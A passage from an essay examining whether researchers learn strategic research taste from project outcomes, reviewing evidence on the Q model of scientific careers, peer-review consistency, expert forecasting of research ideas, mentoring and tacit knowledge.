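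However, when a supervisor picks a student's first projects, the resulting papers reflect the supervisor's taste, so the student could learn a great deal in those years without the papers' citation counts changing.

The rule also has exceptions. According to *Scientific elite revisited* (2020), Nobel laureates' prize-winning papers do not fall at random points in their careers, though their other papers do.

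### The Q model

Random timing doesn't mean that all scientists are equally good. Sinatra and colleagues first tried a model in which every paper's citations came from the same distribution, whoever wrote it. It couldn't explain why some people kept writing highly cited papers. They then gave each scientist a constant, Q, and modelled a paper's citations after ten years as

c₁₀ = Q × p

where p is the project's potential. The model draws p at random from one distribution for everyone. In logarithms, the equation becomes ln c₁₀ = ln Q + ln p, so a scientist's average log citations, minus a constant, give an estimate of ln Q. A single famous paper has little effect on it. Three physicists who had each written about 100 papers had Q values of 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

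Among the physicists, ln Q has a variance of 0.21 and ln p, the luck in each paper, has a variance of 0.93, so luck accounts for 0.93/(0.93 + 0.21), or 82%, of the variation in log citations. A scientist whose Q is one standard deviation above average gets about 1.6 times as many citations as a typical scientist. A later re-analysis of 20,296 scientists from many disciplines put luck's share at about 80%. It also found that seven papers are enough to estimate Q for research, while a hiring decision would need about 17.

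In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) estimated a much lower share for luck, between 52% and 56% in the scientific fields they highlight, with theoretical computer science near the bottom of that range. Short careers may explain the difference, because the average of a few papers contains a lot of luck, which is easy to mistake for a lasting difference between people. With three papers per person, the physicists' variances would make luck's share look like 54%.

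If scientists learned to choose better, their Q should rise. Sinatra and colleagues measured Q over a moving window of 30 papers. For about three quarters of the scientists, Q varied no more than luck would explain, and for the rest the extra variation never exceeded 15%. They also compared the first and second halves of the careers of 823 scientists with at least 50 papers. For 95.1% of them, the change in Q was within the range produced by shuffling the order of their papers.

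Comparing the two halves of a career could miss a lot of learning in any one scientist. With 25 papers in each half, luck alone can raise or lower the average by a factor of 1.7, so a scientist whose papers became 50% more cited could look unchanged. An improvement shared by all scientists would be easier to detect. If the range covers 95% of shuffled careers, a 30% gain for everyone would have put about 16% of scientists with 50 papers outside it, and a doubling would have put 72% outside. The actual figure was 4.9%. But a 10% gain for everyone would have put only about 6% outside, so this test can't rule out slow, modest learning.

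The model also includes no skill in choosing projects, which is the core of strategic taste. Everyone draws projects from the same pool of potential, and Q represents how well a scientist uses a project's potential. This is an assumption, because nobody can observe that potential separately from the resulting paper. A scientist who consistently chose better projects would have a higher average and therefore a higher Q. If the same scientist sometimes chose well and sometimes badly, the difference would count as luck in the model.

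A flat Q therefore means only that the combined effect of choice and execution stayed about the same. A professor might choose better projects than before but have less time for each.

### Departures from a constant Q

A scientist's best papers tend to come close together, whereas they would be scattered independently through the career if Q were constant. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers*, studied 20,040 scientists and found that a person's two most cited papers were 1.57 times as likely to appear back to back as they would be by chance. The pattern fits a model in which scientists have hot streaks, rising to a higher level of performance for a while and then falling back. About 90% of the scientists had at least one hot streak, and most of those had only one. Streaks typically lasted around 3.7 years and could start at any point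 in a career. Scientists did not publish more during a streak.

Scientists who learn to choose better should keep the skill, so learning doesn't easily explain a temporary hot streak. A more natural explanation is that a scientist found a productive line of work and wrote several good papers before it ran out. If so, those papers all came from one strategic choice, and scientists get fewer independent lessons about choosing than the number of papers they publish.

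Incentives can also change what scientists choose. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) followed 12,611 American academics from five years before tenure, a permanent post, to five years after. After tenure, fewer of their papers were among the 5% most cited for their field and year. Their most cited paper tended to come early, whereas comparable researchers outside the tenure system followed the random-impact rule. But the academics' papers became more novel after tenure, combining earlier work in more unusual ways, and about two thirds of the academics took up at least one new topic.

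The lower hit rate doesn't necessarily mean worse judgement. Job security lets people take on riskier projects, which fail more often even when they are worth trying. Universities also grant tenure partly for highly cited work, so the sample probably contains many people who had been lucky before tenure. Researchers who started a new topic after tenure did better with papers on it than with papers that continued their old topics, so moving on may have been a good choice for them.

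The newest test of a constant Q comes from open-source software, which is closer to machine learning than physics is. In *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) studied programmers who publish packages, pieces of code that others can build on. They measured each project's impact by how many other packages depended on it five years later, compared with projects of the same year and type. In a sample of about 14,000 careers, a programmer's biggest success came at a nearly random point, though slightly more often among early projects. If programmers learned to choose better, we would expect it to come more often among later ones.

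Ibrahim and Zaki then separated a lasting personal factor from temporary momentum, where one success draws attention to the next few projects. They calculated r(k), the correlation between the impacts of projects that are k places apart in the same career, and fitted

r(k) = A + Bρᵏ

The term Bρᵏ shrinks as projects get further apart, while A stays the same. In the main analysis, the lasting part A was 0.25, only 19% of A + B. But the records of which packages depend on which have a gap from 2020 to 2022, which Ibrahim and Zaki filled with estimates. When they left out the affected data, the lasting share rose to 35% in one half of their sample and 100% in the other.

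It is therefore unclear how constant the personal factor is. Among 421 programmers active both before 2020 and after 2022, rankings in the two periods had a correlation of only 0.30, probably in part because the estimates are noisy.

### What a flat Q could mean

Even if Q is roughly flat, people may still learn taste. At least five explanations fit, and they predict different things.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see |
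|---|---|
| Taste is fixed early in life | People differ from their first papers on, whoever trained them |
| People learn taste before their first papers | People differ from their first papers on, and the better-trained start higher |
| Ageing and a moving field cancel the gains | Papers improve for some years before they decline, especially if the scientist keeps up with new ideas |
| Citations reflect position and collaborators | Impact changes when a scientist's reputation, job or co-authors change |
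| People who failed to learn have left | Those who stay improve in their early attempts, and those who leave do not |

Citation records start with a scientist's first paper, so they can't show whether a high Q came from inheritance, childhood, school or doctoral training. Comparing the students of different supervisors can show whether training makes a difference. But if taste is in place by the first paper, whatever its origin, scientists did not learn it from the outcomes of their own projects, and the argument from the human case fails at its third step.

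### Ageing and selective exit

In *Publish or Perish*, Yu, Marschke and colleagues (2023) used 5.6 million biomedical papers from 1980 to 2009 to study the effect of ageing on scientists' work. Citations per paper rose with experience and then fell when they compared scientists at different career stages, but fell throughout the career when they compared each scientist only with themselves in the same role. Papers by the least experienced first authors, who usually do the experiments, received 19 more citations than papers by the most experienced ones (65% of the average). For last authors, who usually run the laboratory, the difference was 14 citations (48%).

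The rise in the simple comparison came from selective exit. Scientists whose work attracts few citations tend to stop publishing, so those who remain are better on average than the beginners. A head of department who compared senior and junior colleagues could easily mistake the senior ones' better papers for evidence of learning.

Scientists could still be learning from experience, with the effects of ageing hiding their improvement. Yu and colleagues found that older scientists use fewer new concepts and cite older, less influential work. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* reports that the average age of a scientist's references grows by about a month with each year of their career. In a fast-moving field, what someone learned from a project ten years ago may no longer apply.

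If scientists learned quickly, their papers should improve for a few years before ageing has much effect. But in biomedicine, citations to scientists' papers decline from the start of their careers, so any learning would have to be weaker, even then, than whatever lowers citations.

The true decline may be smaller than these figures suggest. People whose first papers were lucky are more likely to stay in science, and that luck doesn't last, so their later papers would get fewer citations even if their ability never changed. The same bias would affect the physicists, since Sinatra and colleagues studied only long careers and found that early impact slightly raised the chance of staying. The physicists could therefore have improved slightly even though their measured Q stayed flat.

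A scientist's best papers also hold up better over a career than their average ones. In another analysis, Yu and colleagues compared the papers each scientist published in their first five years with the same number of their best papers from each later five-year period. The later papers attracted about as many citations as the early ones for the first 20 to 25 years of a career, after which citations fell sharply. Matt Clancy, who writes a newsletter about research on innovation, concludes that scientists in mid-career write as many good papers as they did when young, along with many extra papers that have little impact.

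If scientists were getting better at recognising weak projects, we wouldn't expect them to publish so many extra weak papers. A professor may take on a weak project for other reasons, such as giving a student experience. But Yu and colleagues found that the decline looked the same after they accounted for how many papers each scientist was co-authoring, so a growing load of student projects probably doesn't explain all of it.

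Keeping up with new ideas may slow the decline. Lin, Risha and colleagues (2026), in *The Longevity of Innovation*, studied 87,419 scientists with careers of at least 40 years. They used a disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a work without also citing the older work it drew on. Scientists became less likely to write highly disruptive papers as they aged, but those who kept moving into new fields remained more likely to write them than those who specialised. Late in their careers, the scientists who kept moving were about as likely to write such papers as specialists who were just starting. This is consistent with outdated knowledge cancelling some of the gains from experience, but it isn't direct evidence of learning, because even the scientists who kept moving became less likely to write disruptive papers with age.

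Researchers also disagree about what the index measures. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) argues that it may mostly measure how far a paper generalises earlier work, not whether it starts something new. However, the alternative measures in that paper also fall with academic age. *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023) found that a computer scientist's most disruptive paper, unlike their most cited one, does not come at an entirely random point in their career.

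### Reputation and collaborators

Differences in Q can arise even if nobody has more talent than anyone else. In *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, Simkin (2021) simulated 1,000 scientists who each published 25 equally good papers. Most new citations were copied from earlier reference lists, and authors were more likely to copy a citation to someone whose work already had many citations. In over half of the runs, at least one scientist had three or more of the 25 most cited papers after ten simulated years. If citations were independent of reputation, the chance of this would be about 0.2%.

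Simkin also found an error in how Sinatra and colleagues had calculated the predictions of their model without individual differences. After correcting it, Simkin found that the Q model still fitted better, but by a much smaller margin.

Simkin's simulation shows that reputation can create stars, but all its papers appear at once, so it can't show how impact changes over a career. Reputations grow over time, so if they mattered this much, scientists' later papers should get more citations than their early ones. For Q to stay flat, the papers would have to get worse about as fast as the scientists' reputations improved, which would be even harder to reconcile with learning.

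There is less reason to think that Q mainly reflects collaborators. Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out any one collaborator barely changed a scientist's Q. Janosov and colleagues mapped who worked with whom among film directors, pop musicians and mathematicians, and found that a person's place in the network did not predict when their biggest hit would come. Neither result rules out that a rich laboratory or a famous university helps. Sinatra and colleagues say they don't know how much Q depends on a scientist's education or institution. For similar reasons, Ibrahim and Zaki interpret their lasting factor as a mixture of skill, visibility and position.

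Citations can also miss excellent judgement. Simkin checked a list of the 100,000 most cited scientists and found only 22 of 60 Fields Medal winners and 6 of 22 Abel Prize winners, though these are two of the highest honours in mathematics. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not on the list. The list is still informative, since it includes 27% of the Abel winners but less than 1% of all mathematicians.

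### Who learns from failed attempts?

Publication records tend to miss people who failed to learn, because abandoned projects produce no paper and people who leave science stop publishing. Grant applications are a better source because funders also keep records of the rejected ones. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2019) analysed 776,721 applications by 139,091 researchers for the main research grant of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH).

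Researchers who failed several times before winning a grant scored better on their last failed application than on their first, so they weren't just trying until they got lucky. Yin and colleagues compared them with people who failed and then didn't apply again for at least five years. Both groups had made about the same number of attempts, and among people with many failures, the two groups' first applications had scored about equally well. But only the eventual winners improved.

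For NIH applicants, the improvement between the first and second attempts is weak evidence on its own (p = 0.09), although comparisons with later attempts gave the same result. Eventual winners differed more clearly from other applicants in speed. They reapplied sooner after each failure, and the difference was already present by the second failure.

This supports the idea that some people learn from failure while others don't and eventually give up. It doesn't explain the flat Q by itself, because the physicists who stayed should then have improved. They may have done their learning before their first papers, or learned something that citations don't measure, such as how to write a convincing proposal.

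To explain the split, Yin and colleagues modelled an application as a set of components, such as the budget and the preliminary data, each with a score between 0 and 1. For each component, the applicant either writes a new version, which gets a random score, or reuses the best version from the last k attempts. If that version scored x, the applicant writes a new one with probability (1 − x)^α, and so usually reuses good versions.

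The applicant keeps improving only if k exceeds 1/α, which is two when α is 0.5. Someone who draws on only the last attempt soon stops improving, because good versions get lost. Someone who draws on the last three improves at the same long-run rate as someone who remembers every failure. A small difference in habits can therefore lead to very different results.

The applicant in the model knows the score of every component, which is a dense signal. Someone who learned only that the whole application had failed would not know which parts to keep. The model therefore does little to support the argument from the human case, even though its applicant needs to remember only a few failures. Real NIH applicants also get more than a single result, since reviewers give them written criticism.

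## Can experienced researchers tell in advance which work will succeed?

Asking experts to assess work before anyone knows how it will turn out tests their judgement more directly than citation records do. If the experts do little better than chance, there is less skill to explain as something learned from a few dozen project outcomes.

Such tests can measure three different abilities: agreeing with peers about which work is good, predicting how the field will receive it, and predicting whether it is true or useful. An expert can have one of these abilities without the others. Cortes and Lawrence (2021) point out in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* that if reviewers all chose papers by the number of references, they would agree perfectly and still be wrong about quality.

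### Two committees, one paper

Cortes and Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 NeurIPS conference, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two independent committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. One accepted 43 papers and the other 44, and 22 papers were accepted by both. A second round of reviewing would therefore have replaced about half of the accepted papers, though with so few papers the true share could be anywhere from just over a third to about 60%.

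The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0%, compared with 35.1% if they had accepted papers at random at the same rate. One committee rejected 50.6% of the papers the other accepted, compared with 77% by chance.

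The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One picked 29 papers for a talk or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only three papers were on both lists. Organisers also consider a paper's broad appeal when they make these choices, but the low overlap is still discouraging for strategic taste, because a few exceptional projects often account for much of a researcher's influence.

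Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement comes from by treating each score as the sum of a part shared by all the paper's reviewers (variance 1.28), the reviewer's general leniency (0.24), and the reviewer's personal opinion of the paper (1.27). After correcting for leniency, about half of the variation in scores was shared and half was personal opinion, so one reviewer's score is a poor predictor of another's.

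### Agreement about research proposals

Someone choosing a project has only a plan to judge, and people agree even less about plans than conference reviewers do about papers with results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this agreement in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. It started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 worked out what questions might have led to these proposals, then wrote new proposals for those questions. The final set had 45 questions with three proposals each.

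Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the new proposals, with four assigned to each question. They scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each researcher spent about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two people in the other pair, who had not taken part in the same discussion.

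| Preferences compared | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

Two researchers choosing at random would agree half the time, so the first two rows show almost no agreement beyond chance. Discussion made no difference overall. It seemed to help only where researchers were strongly confident afterwards, which was true of about a fifth of the preferences. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons and could easily be ten points too high or too low, and the 83% comes from only 18.

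To build a test for AI models, Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that a researcher was strongly confident in after discussion, with scores at least two points apart. They also paired proposals from different questions and let no proposal appear more than ten times. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agreed with the chosen answer 77% of the time, but often nobody else had scored both proposals, so the estimate usually compares scores from two different people. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

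Filtering out close calls raises agreement without making anyone a better judge. Suppose two researchers compare pairs of proposals, and the score differences they see have a correlation of 0.3. They will prefer the same proposal in about 60% of all pairs, but in about 74% of pairs where the first researcher sees a difference of two standard deviations. Agreement is higher in those pairs because a difference that large is less likely to come from one person's quirks alone.

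Asking for strong confidence probably also removes topics that a researcher knows little about, and discussion can correct simple errors. In 17% of the 129 disagreements that came up in discussion, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one of them didn't know about relevant earlier work. But a short conversation is unlikely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how methods or future AI systems would behave, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of finishing.

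The 77% agreement therefore applies to clear cases. Researchers choosing between two plausible projects mostly face pairs like those the filter removed, where agreement was close to chance. The figure may also be somewhat too high, because Baig and colleagues justified their filters by the agreement they saw in the same data. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 answers. Excluding the four most frequent proposals lowers agreement to about 70%.

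Baig and colleagues then tested 19 AI models released between October 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, choosing the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst at 41%. If 19 models guessed at random on 92 pairs, we would expect the best to score about 60%, so the top score alone is weak evidence of shared taste. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% as it was allowed to reason longer, which is more encouraging.

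Some of the models' errors came from misapplying the instructions. The models received the same rubric as the researchers, with instructions not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but they often did so when both proposals answered the same question. Hiding the question raised the accuracy of five leading models on those pairs by 17 points on average. On the 74 pairs from different questions, Fable 5 scored 69%, compared with an estimated 76% for researchers. The researchers had also discussed the proposals with a colleague, while each model worked alone.

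Nobody carried out the proposals, so TASTE can't show whether the ones researchers preferred would have led to better research, and there is some reason to doubt that they would have. Five of the models also rated which proposal in each pair was more novel and which was more important. The researchers' preferences correlated with the novelty ratings at 0.36 to 0.51, but with the importance ratings at only 0.07 to 0.23. The models may have misjudged importance, but the researchers may also have shared a preference for novelty that has little to do with what turns out to be useful.

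### Predicting how a field will receive work

Seven years after the 2014 conference, Cortes and Lawrence looked up how often other researchers had cited the submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review scores and the logarithm of citations was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, out of 1,264, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Cortes and Lawrence conclude that reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

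Reviewers had also been asked whether each paper might have a major impact. Their answers predicted citations slightly better, with a correlation of 0.16 among accepted papers. The best predictor was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clearly written papers make reviewers more confident and later attract more citations.

The near-zero correlation among accepted papers partly reflects range restriction. Committees accept mostly high-scoring papers, whose scores vary less than those of all submissions, and a narrower range of scores makes any correlation look weaker. If the correlation among all submissions is r, and selection reduces the standard deviation of the scores to a fraction u of what it was, the correlation within the selected group is

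r′ = ru/√(1 − r² + r²u²)

If scores follow a normal distribution and committees accept the top quarter, u is about 0.49 for accepted papers and 0.73 for rejected ones. A correlation of 0.3 among all submissions would shrink to 0.22 among rejected papers, which matches the data, and to 0.15 among accepted ones. The measured correlation among accepted papers is 0.05, about two standard errors below 0.15. Range restriction therefore explains some of the difference between the two groups, but probably not all of it.

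Combining accepted and rejected papers would avoid this problem, but acceptance brings a paper attention, which can bring citations, so the committee's verdict may be partly self-fulfilling. Comparing only papers that received the same verdict removes that effect but narrows the range of scores.

Even a correlation of 0.3 would mean that scores explain only 9% of the variation in log citations. If nobody could predict better than that, thirty papers would give about two bits of information on which rule for choosing projects is best, enough to tell four rules apart. For the argument from the human case, weak foresight therefore means that there is less skill to explain, but also that researchers can learn less from the outcomes of their projects.

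### Grant review

Grant reviewers judge research plans, as researchers do when they choose a project. Panels at the NIH give each application a percentile score, where lower is better. In 2015, two economists compared these scores with the results of more than 130,000 funded grants. Grants with scores ten points worse were 19% less likely to produce a high-impact publication and 14% less likely to produce a patent, according to Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research*. The economist Lars Lefgren told the magazine that reviewers do, on average, have some idea of which research will succeed.

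The economists compared grants that the same panel had scored in the same year, and controlled for each applicant's past publications, earlier grants, experience and institution. Grants with scores ten points worse still had about 15% fewer citations, so the panels saw something in the proposals that applicants' records didn't show.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, drew a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Scores explained less than 1% of the variation in citations. When a grant from the more cited half was compared with one from the less cited half, the more cited grant had the better score only about 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 334 produced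 no citations.

Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could pick out the best fifth of applications and leave the choice among them to chance. *Research Funding* argues for such a lottery and cites two smaller NIH studies that found reviewers had little ability to predict which grants would be productive.

The two readings of the data are compatible, because one is about averages and the other about individual grants. Even among the grants that Fang and colleagues kept, each one-point improvement in percentile score went with 9.6 more citations. A score of 5 instead of 15 went with about 96 more, a large difference when the average grant in the full data received 291. But the standard deviation across grants was 574, so scores are of little use for predicting what any one grant will achieve. An agency that funds thousands of projects can benefit from an advantage that is small relative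 to this variation, but a researcher who had the same advantage would struggle to notice it in a few dozen projects.

Fang and colleagues' cut-off suits the practical question of how the NIH should choose among strong applications, but it also narrows the range of scores, which can make them look less predictive than they are. Both analyses leave out unfunded applications, so neither can show how well panels recognise bad plans. Scores could also look more predictive than they are if they are self-fulfilling. Fang and colleagues note that the NIH often cuts the budget when it funds an application with a score worse than its usual standard, which could make the project less productive whatever the quality of the idea.

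### Predicting which ideas will work

Citation counts depend partly on fashion and partly on truth. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used a more objective measure, which of two ideas for the same problem performs better on standard tests. They took the ideas and results from conference papers and removed the results from the descriptions. Then they recruited 25 researchers, five for each of five topics, to judge 45 pairs of ideas about language models. Most had published on their assigned topic, and they had written an average of 19 papers each.

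The majority vote picked the better idea in 22 of the 45 pairs, or 48.9%. The individual judgements were not much more consistent than guesses. Researchers agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, but five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote counts towards it.

Wen and colleagues also selected the most accurate researcher on each topic, judging accuracy on the same pairs they then used to report the result. Together these five got 60.0% right. If all 25 researchers had guessed independently, selecting the top scorer on each topic in this way would have given about 69%, so the result doesn't show that a few people have good taste.

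The sample is small enough that the majority's true accuracy on such pairs could be above 60%. Researchers also spent only nine minutes on each judgement, and the pairs were probably harder than usual. The range of quality was restricted too, because both ideas in each pair had been good enough for someone to test and report in a published paper. Still, researchers who could reliably tell good ideas from bad ones should have done better.

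Some of what makes an idea work can be predicted from its description, even though the experts didn't predict it in nine minutes. Wen and colleagues trained the AI model GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. Before the training, it scored close to chance. Afterward, it got 64.4% of the 45 pairs right, 77% of a larger set of 1,585, and 63.6% of 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models for the same kind of task. However, the 6,000 outcomes used to train GPT-4.1 are hundreds of times as many as a researcher sees from their own projects.

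Wen and colleagues found that when the worse of two ideas was the more mathematically complex one, it often misled the researchers but not the trained model. *Two rules for good research taste* describes this attraction to difficult mathematics as a beginner's error, but researchers with many publications evidently make it too.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, had researchers carry out ideas that experts had already rated, to test whether the ratings predicted success. The ideas were for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and some by an AI model. Si and colleagues randomly assigned 43 of the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another group of experts reviewed the papers without knowing whether a person or an AI model had proposed the idea.

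Random assignment makes this an unusually clean test. A high rating could not help an idea succeed by attracting a better researcher or more money, and the test included ideas with low ratings.

The first ratings were weak predictors of the final ones. For the 19 human ideas, the correlation between overall scores before and after the work was 0.16, and for expected and actual effectiveness it was 0.02. For the 24 AI ideas, the same correlations were −0.09 and 0.17. AI ideas rated more exciting at first tended to produce less exciting papers (correlation −0.32). These estimates are imprecise. With only 19 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.16 is compatible with a true one from about −0.3 to nearly 0.6. The final reviews are also noisy, which would hide some real foresight.

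The experts' bias in favour of AI ideas is clearer. Before the work, they rated the expected effectiveness of AI ideas at 6.0 out of 10 on average and that of human ideas at 4.8. Afterwards, the average for AI ideas fell to 4.1, while the average for human ideas stayed at 4.8. The final gap is too small to show that the human ideas were better, but the scores for AI ideas clearly fell by more.

The reviewers' comments suggest a reason. When they read the proposals, they often assumed that the method would succeed and asked whether the result would then be interesting. One said that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that the paper might not exist if the method failed. Once the work was done, nearly all of them considered how well the method had worked, and they noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs they had overlooked in the proposals. They had been judging how good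 a project would be if it succeeded, but strategic taste also requires estimating how likely it is to succeed.

### Rating a summary and steering a project

In all these studies, experts judge other people's work from a document. A researcher might be bad at that and still have excellent taste, if taste shows mainly in how they steer their own projects. For example, they might start with a mediocre idea, see in the second week why it will fail, and turn it into a better one.

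Si and colleagues ruled this out on purpose. The researchers could change details such as the datasets, but not the method itself. When one participant found an idea too vague to test and had to fill in the method with ideas of their own, Si and colleagues stopped the project and left it out of the results. That was sensible for evaluating the original ideas, but it means the study can't show how much a good researcher would have improved those ideas or how soon a good researcher would have dropped the hopeless ones.

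Researchers who steer a project as it develops also have far better information than any rater had. A team can see hundreds of pilot results before committing to a project, while the experts in Wen and colleagues' study had nine minutes to make a judgment and saw no results.

Knowing a project well doesn't guarantee good predictions, however. Beygelzimer and colleagues describe a survey of authors who submitted papers to NeurIPS in 2021. The median author gave their own paper about a 70% chance of acceptance, but only about 26% of papers were accepted. Co-authors disagreed about which of their joint papers was better about a third of the time. When one of an author's papers was accepted and another rejected, the author had ranked the rejected one higher in about a third of cases, which is a respectable record given how arbitrary the committees' decisions were. Authors may therefore be able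 to rank their own projects fairly well even though they are far too optimistic about their chances of acceptance.

If taste is mostly steering, the argument from the human case is weaker, because researchers practise steering on thousands of experiment results rather than a few dozen project outcomes. Steering can't replace choosing a problem, which researchers have to do before they have any results.

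An experiment could separate skill at judging proposals in advance from skill at reading early results. Researchers with different amounts of experience would each rank the same ten proposals, run small pilot experiments for two weeks, and rank them again. Other teams would then carry out all ten so that the rankings could be checked against the results. If the experienced researchers were more accurate only in the second ranking, their advantage would lie in reading early results. If they were already more accurate in the first, they would have the foresight that studies so far have found little evidence of.

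## What do mentors, colleagues and papers teach that outcomes do not?

Most researchers first learn to direct a project with someone more experienced watching. A supervisor can point out a bad experiment before the student runs it, whereas the project's outcome comes a year or more later and doesn't show which decisions led to it.

### One meeting

Suppose a doctoral student is working on the stalled project described earlier, a training method that slightly beats the standard one on small models but not on larger ones. The student brings three possible experiments to the weekly meeting. The first is a two-week search for better settings on the largest model. The second tries the new method on a cleaner dataset and compares the result with the standard method's old score. The third repeats the small-model comparison five times with different random starting points, which takes an afternoon.

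The supervisor rejects the search because the gain on small models may have been noise, in which case no settings will reproduce it. The supervisor also rejects the cleaner dataset because the experiment changes two things at once, and either could explain a better score. The repeats are worth running because the student will know what to do next whatever the result.

The supervisor's three yes-or-no verdicts give the student at most three bits in half an hour, while the verdict on the finished project gives at most one bit about hundreds of decisions combined. The supervisor's reasons are probably more useful than the verdicts, because advice such as "Don't change two things at once" also applies to the student's later experiments. If a bare rejection leaves a hundred equally plausible explanations, hearing the right one provides another 6.6 bits. The student also learns something about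 two experiments that nobody will run, which project outcomes cannot teach.

The researcher in the ledger has 300 such conversations in seven years. If the supervisor gives three verdicts in each, the researcher gets 900 verdicts, compared with 15 project outcomes. Even if the supervisor is wrong 30% of the time, the verdicts could provide up to 107 bits of information, while 15 outcomes with the same error rate could provide up to 1.8. Two years of weekly meetings could in theory provide enough information to identify one rule among a billion.

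That calculation wrongly assumes that the supervisor's mistakes are independent. A harsh reviewer on one paper may not review the next, but a supervisor who overrates elegant methods does so every week. The student learns the supervisor's mistakes along with the rest of their judgment, and more meetings don't correct them. Nanda's comparison of mentors with labelled data has the same limit, since a learner trained on one person's labels also learns that person's errors.

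Advice about which project to choose is also likely to be less reliable than advice about experiments. Both rejections in the meeting rest on the logic of experiments, which an experienced researcher can be fairly sure of. Deciding whether the project is worth another year requires a forecast, and experienced researchers barely agree about research proposals. A supervisor can comment on ten project ideas in an hour, which is far more feedback on project choice than a student could get any other way, but much of it may be wrong.

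### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Supervisors can't put everything they know into words. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi drew attention to tacit knowledge, which people use and pass on by working together but can't fully write down. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts his 1958 argument that an art nobody can specify in detail passes by example from master to apprentice.

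The best-known test of this idea is a study of the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in early 1970. The laser worked at atmospheric pressure, when others had reached only about half of that. It was inexpensive, and someone who had built one before could make a simple version in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to.

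Collins found nobody who had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Every laboratory that passed on the skill had built a working laser itself. Scientists twice tried to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and both attempts failed.

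In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins describes one thing the written accounts left out. The wire from a large capacitor to the top electrode had to be short, or its inductance (its opposition to changes in current) would stop the laser from working. People who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, while those working from a circuit diagram naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long.

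Secrecy could explain some of these failures. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that published articles contain enough to prove that a team did something, but never enough for others to repeat it. British universities saw each other as competitors, and some scientists answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything else.

But the laboratories with working lasers often didn't know what mattered either. One of them supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the machining had to be very precise. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice couldn't do it. Another British group filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Personal contact had passed on a false belief along with the skill, and Collins estimates that sharing what the other groups had found could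 have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

*Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a similar case. Russian physicists had measured how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire crystals, and for about 20 years Western groups failed to repeat the measurements. A Glasgow team succeeded only after visiting Moscow and hosting a member of the Moscow team. Part of the skill was hanging the crystal from a greased silk thread. But Collins also suggests that a small addition to experimental reports would make results easier to repeat, so some of the knowledge we call tacit may just not have been written down yet.

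These cases concern how to make something work, which is closer to execution and tactical taste than to strategic taste. Everyone building a TEA laser already knew that it was possible and worth having, and they could easily tell when one worked because the beam could make the laboratory wall smoke. It was much harder to judge whether to work on such a laser in the first place. A journal rejected the Canadians' first article because the referee found it not particularly interesting.

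Machine learning may also depend less on this kind of knowledge than laser building did, because a paper published with its code gives readers something closer to a working laser than to a circuit diagram. But the code contains only the method the team settled on and doesn't show why they gave up on the others.

### Do good mentors make good researchers, or attract them?

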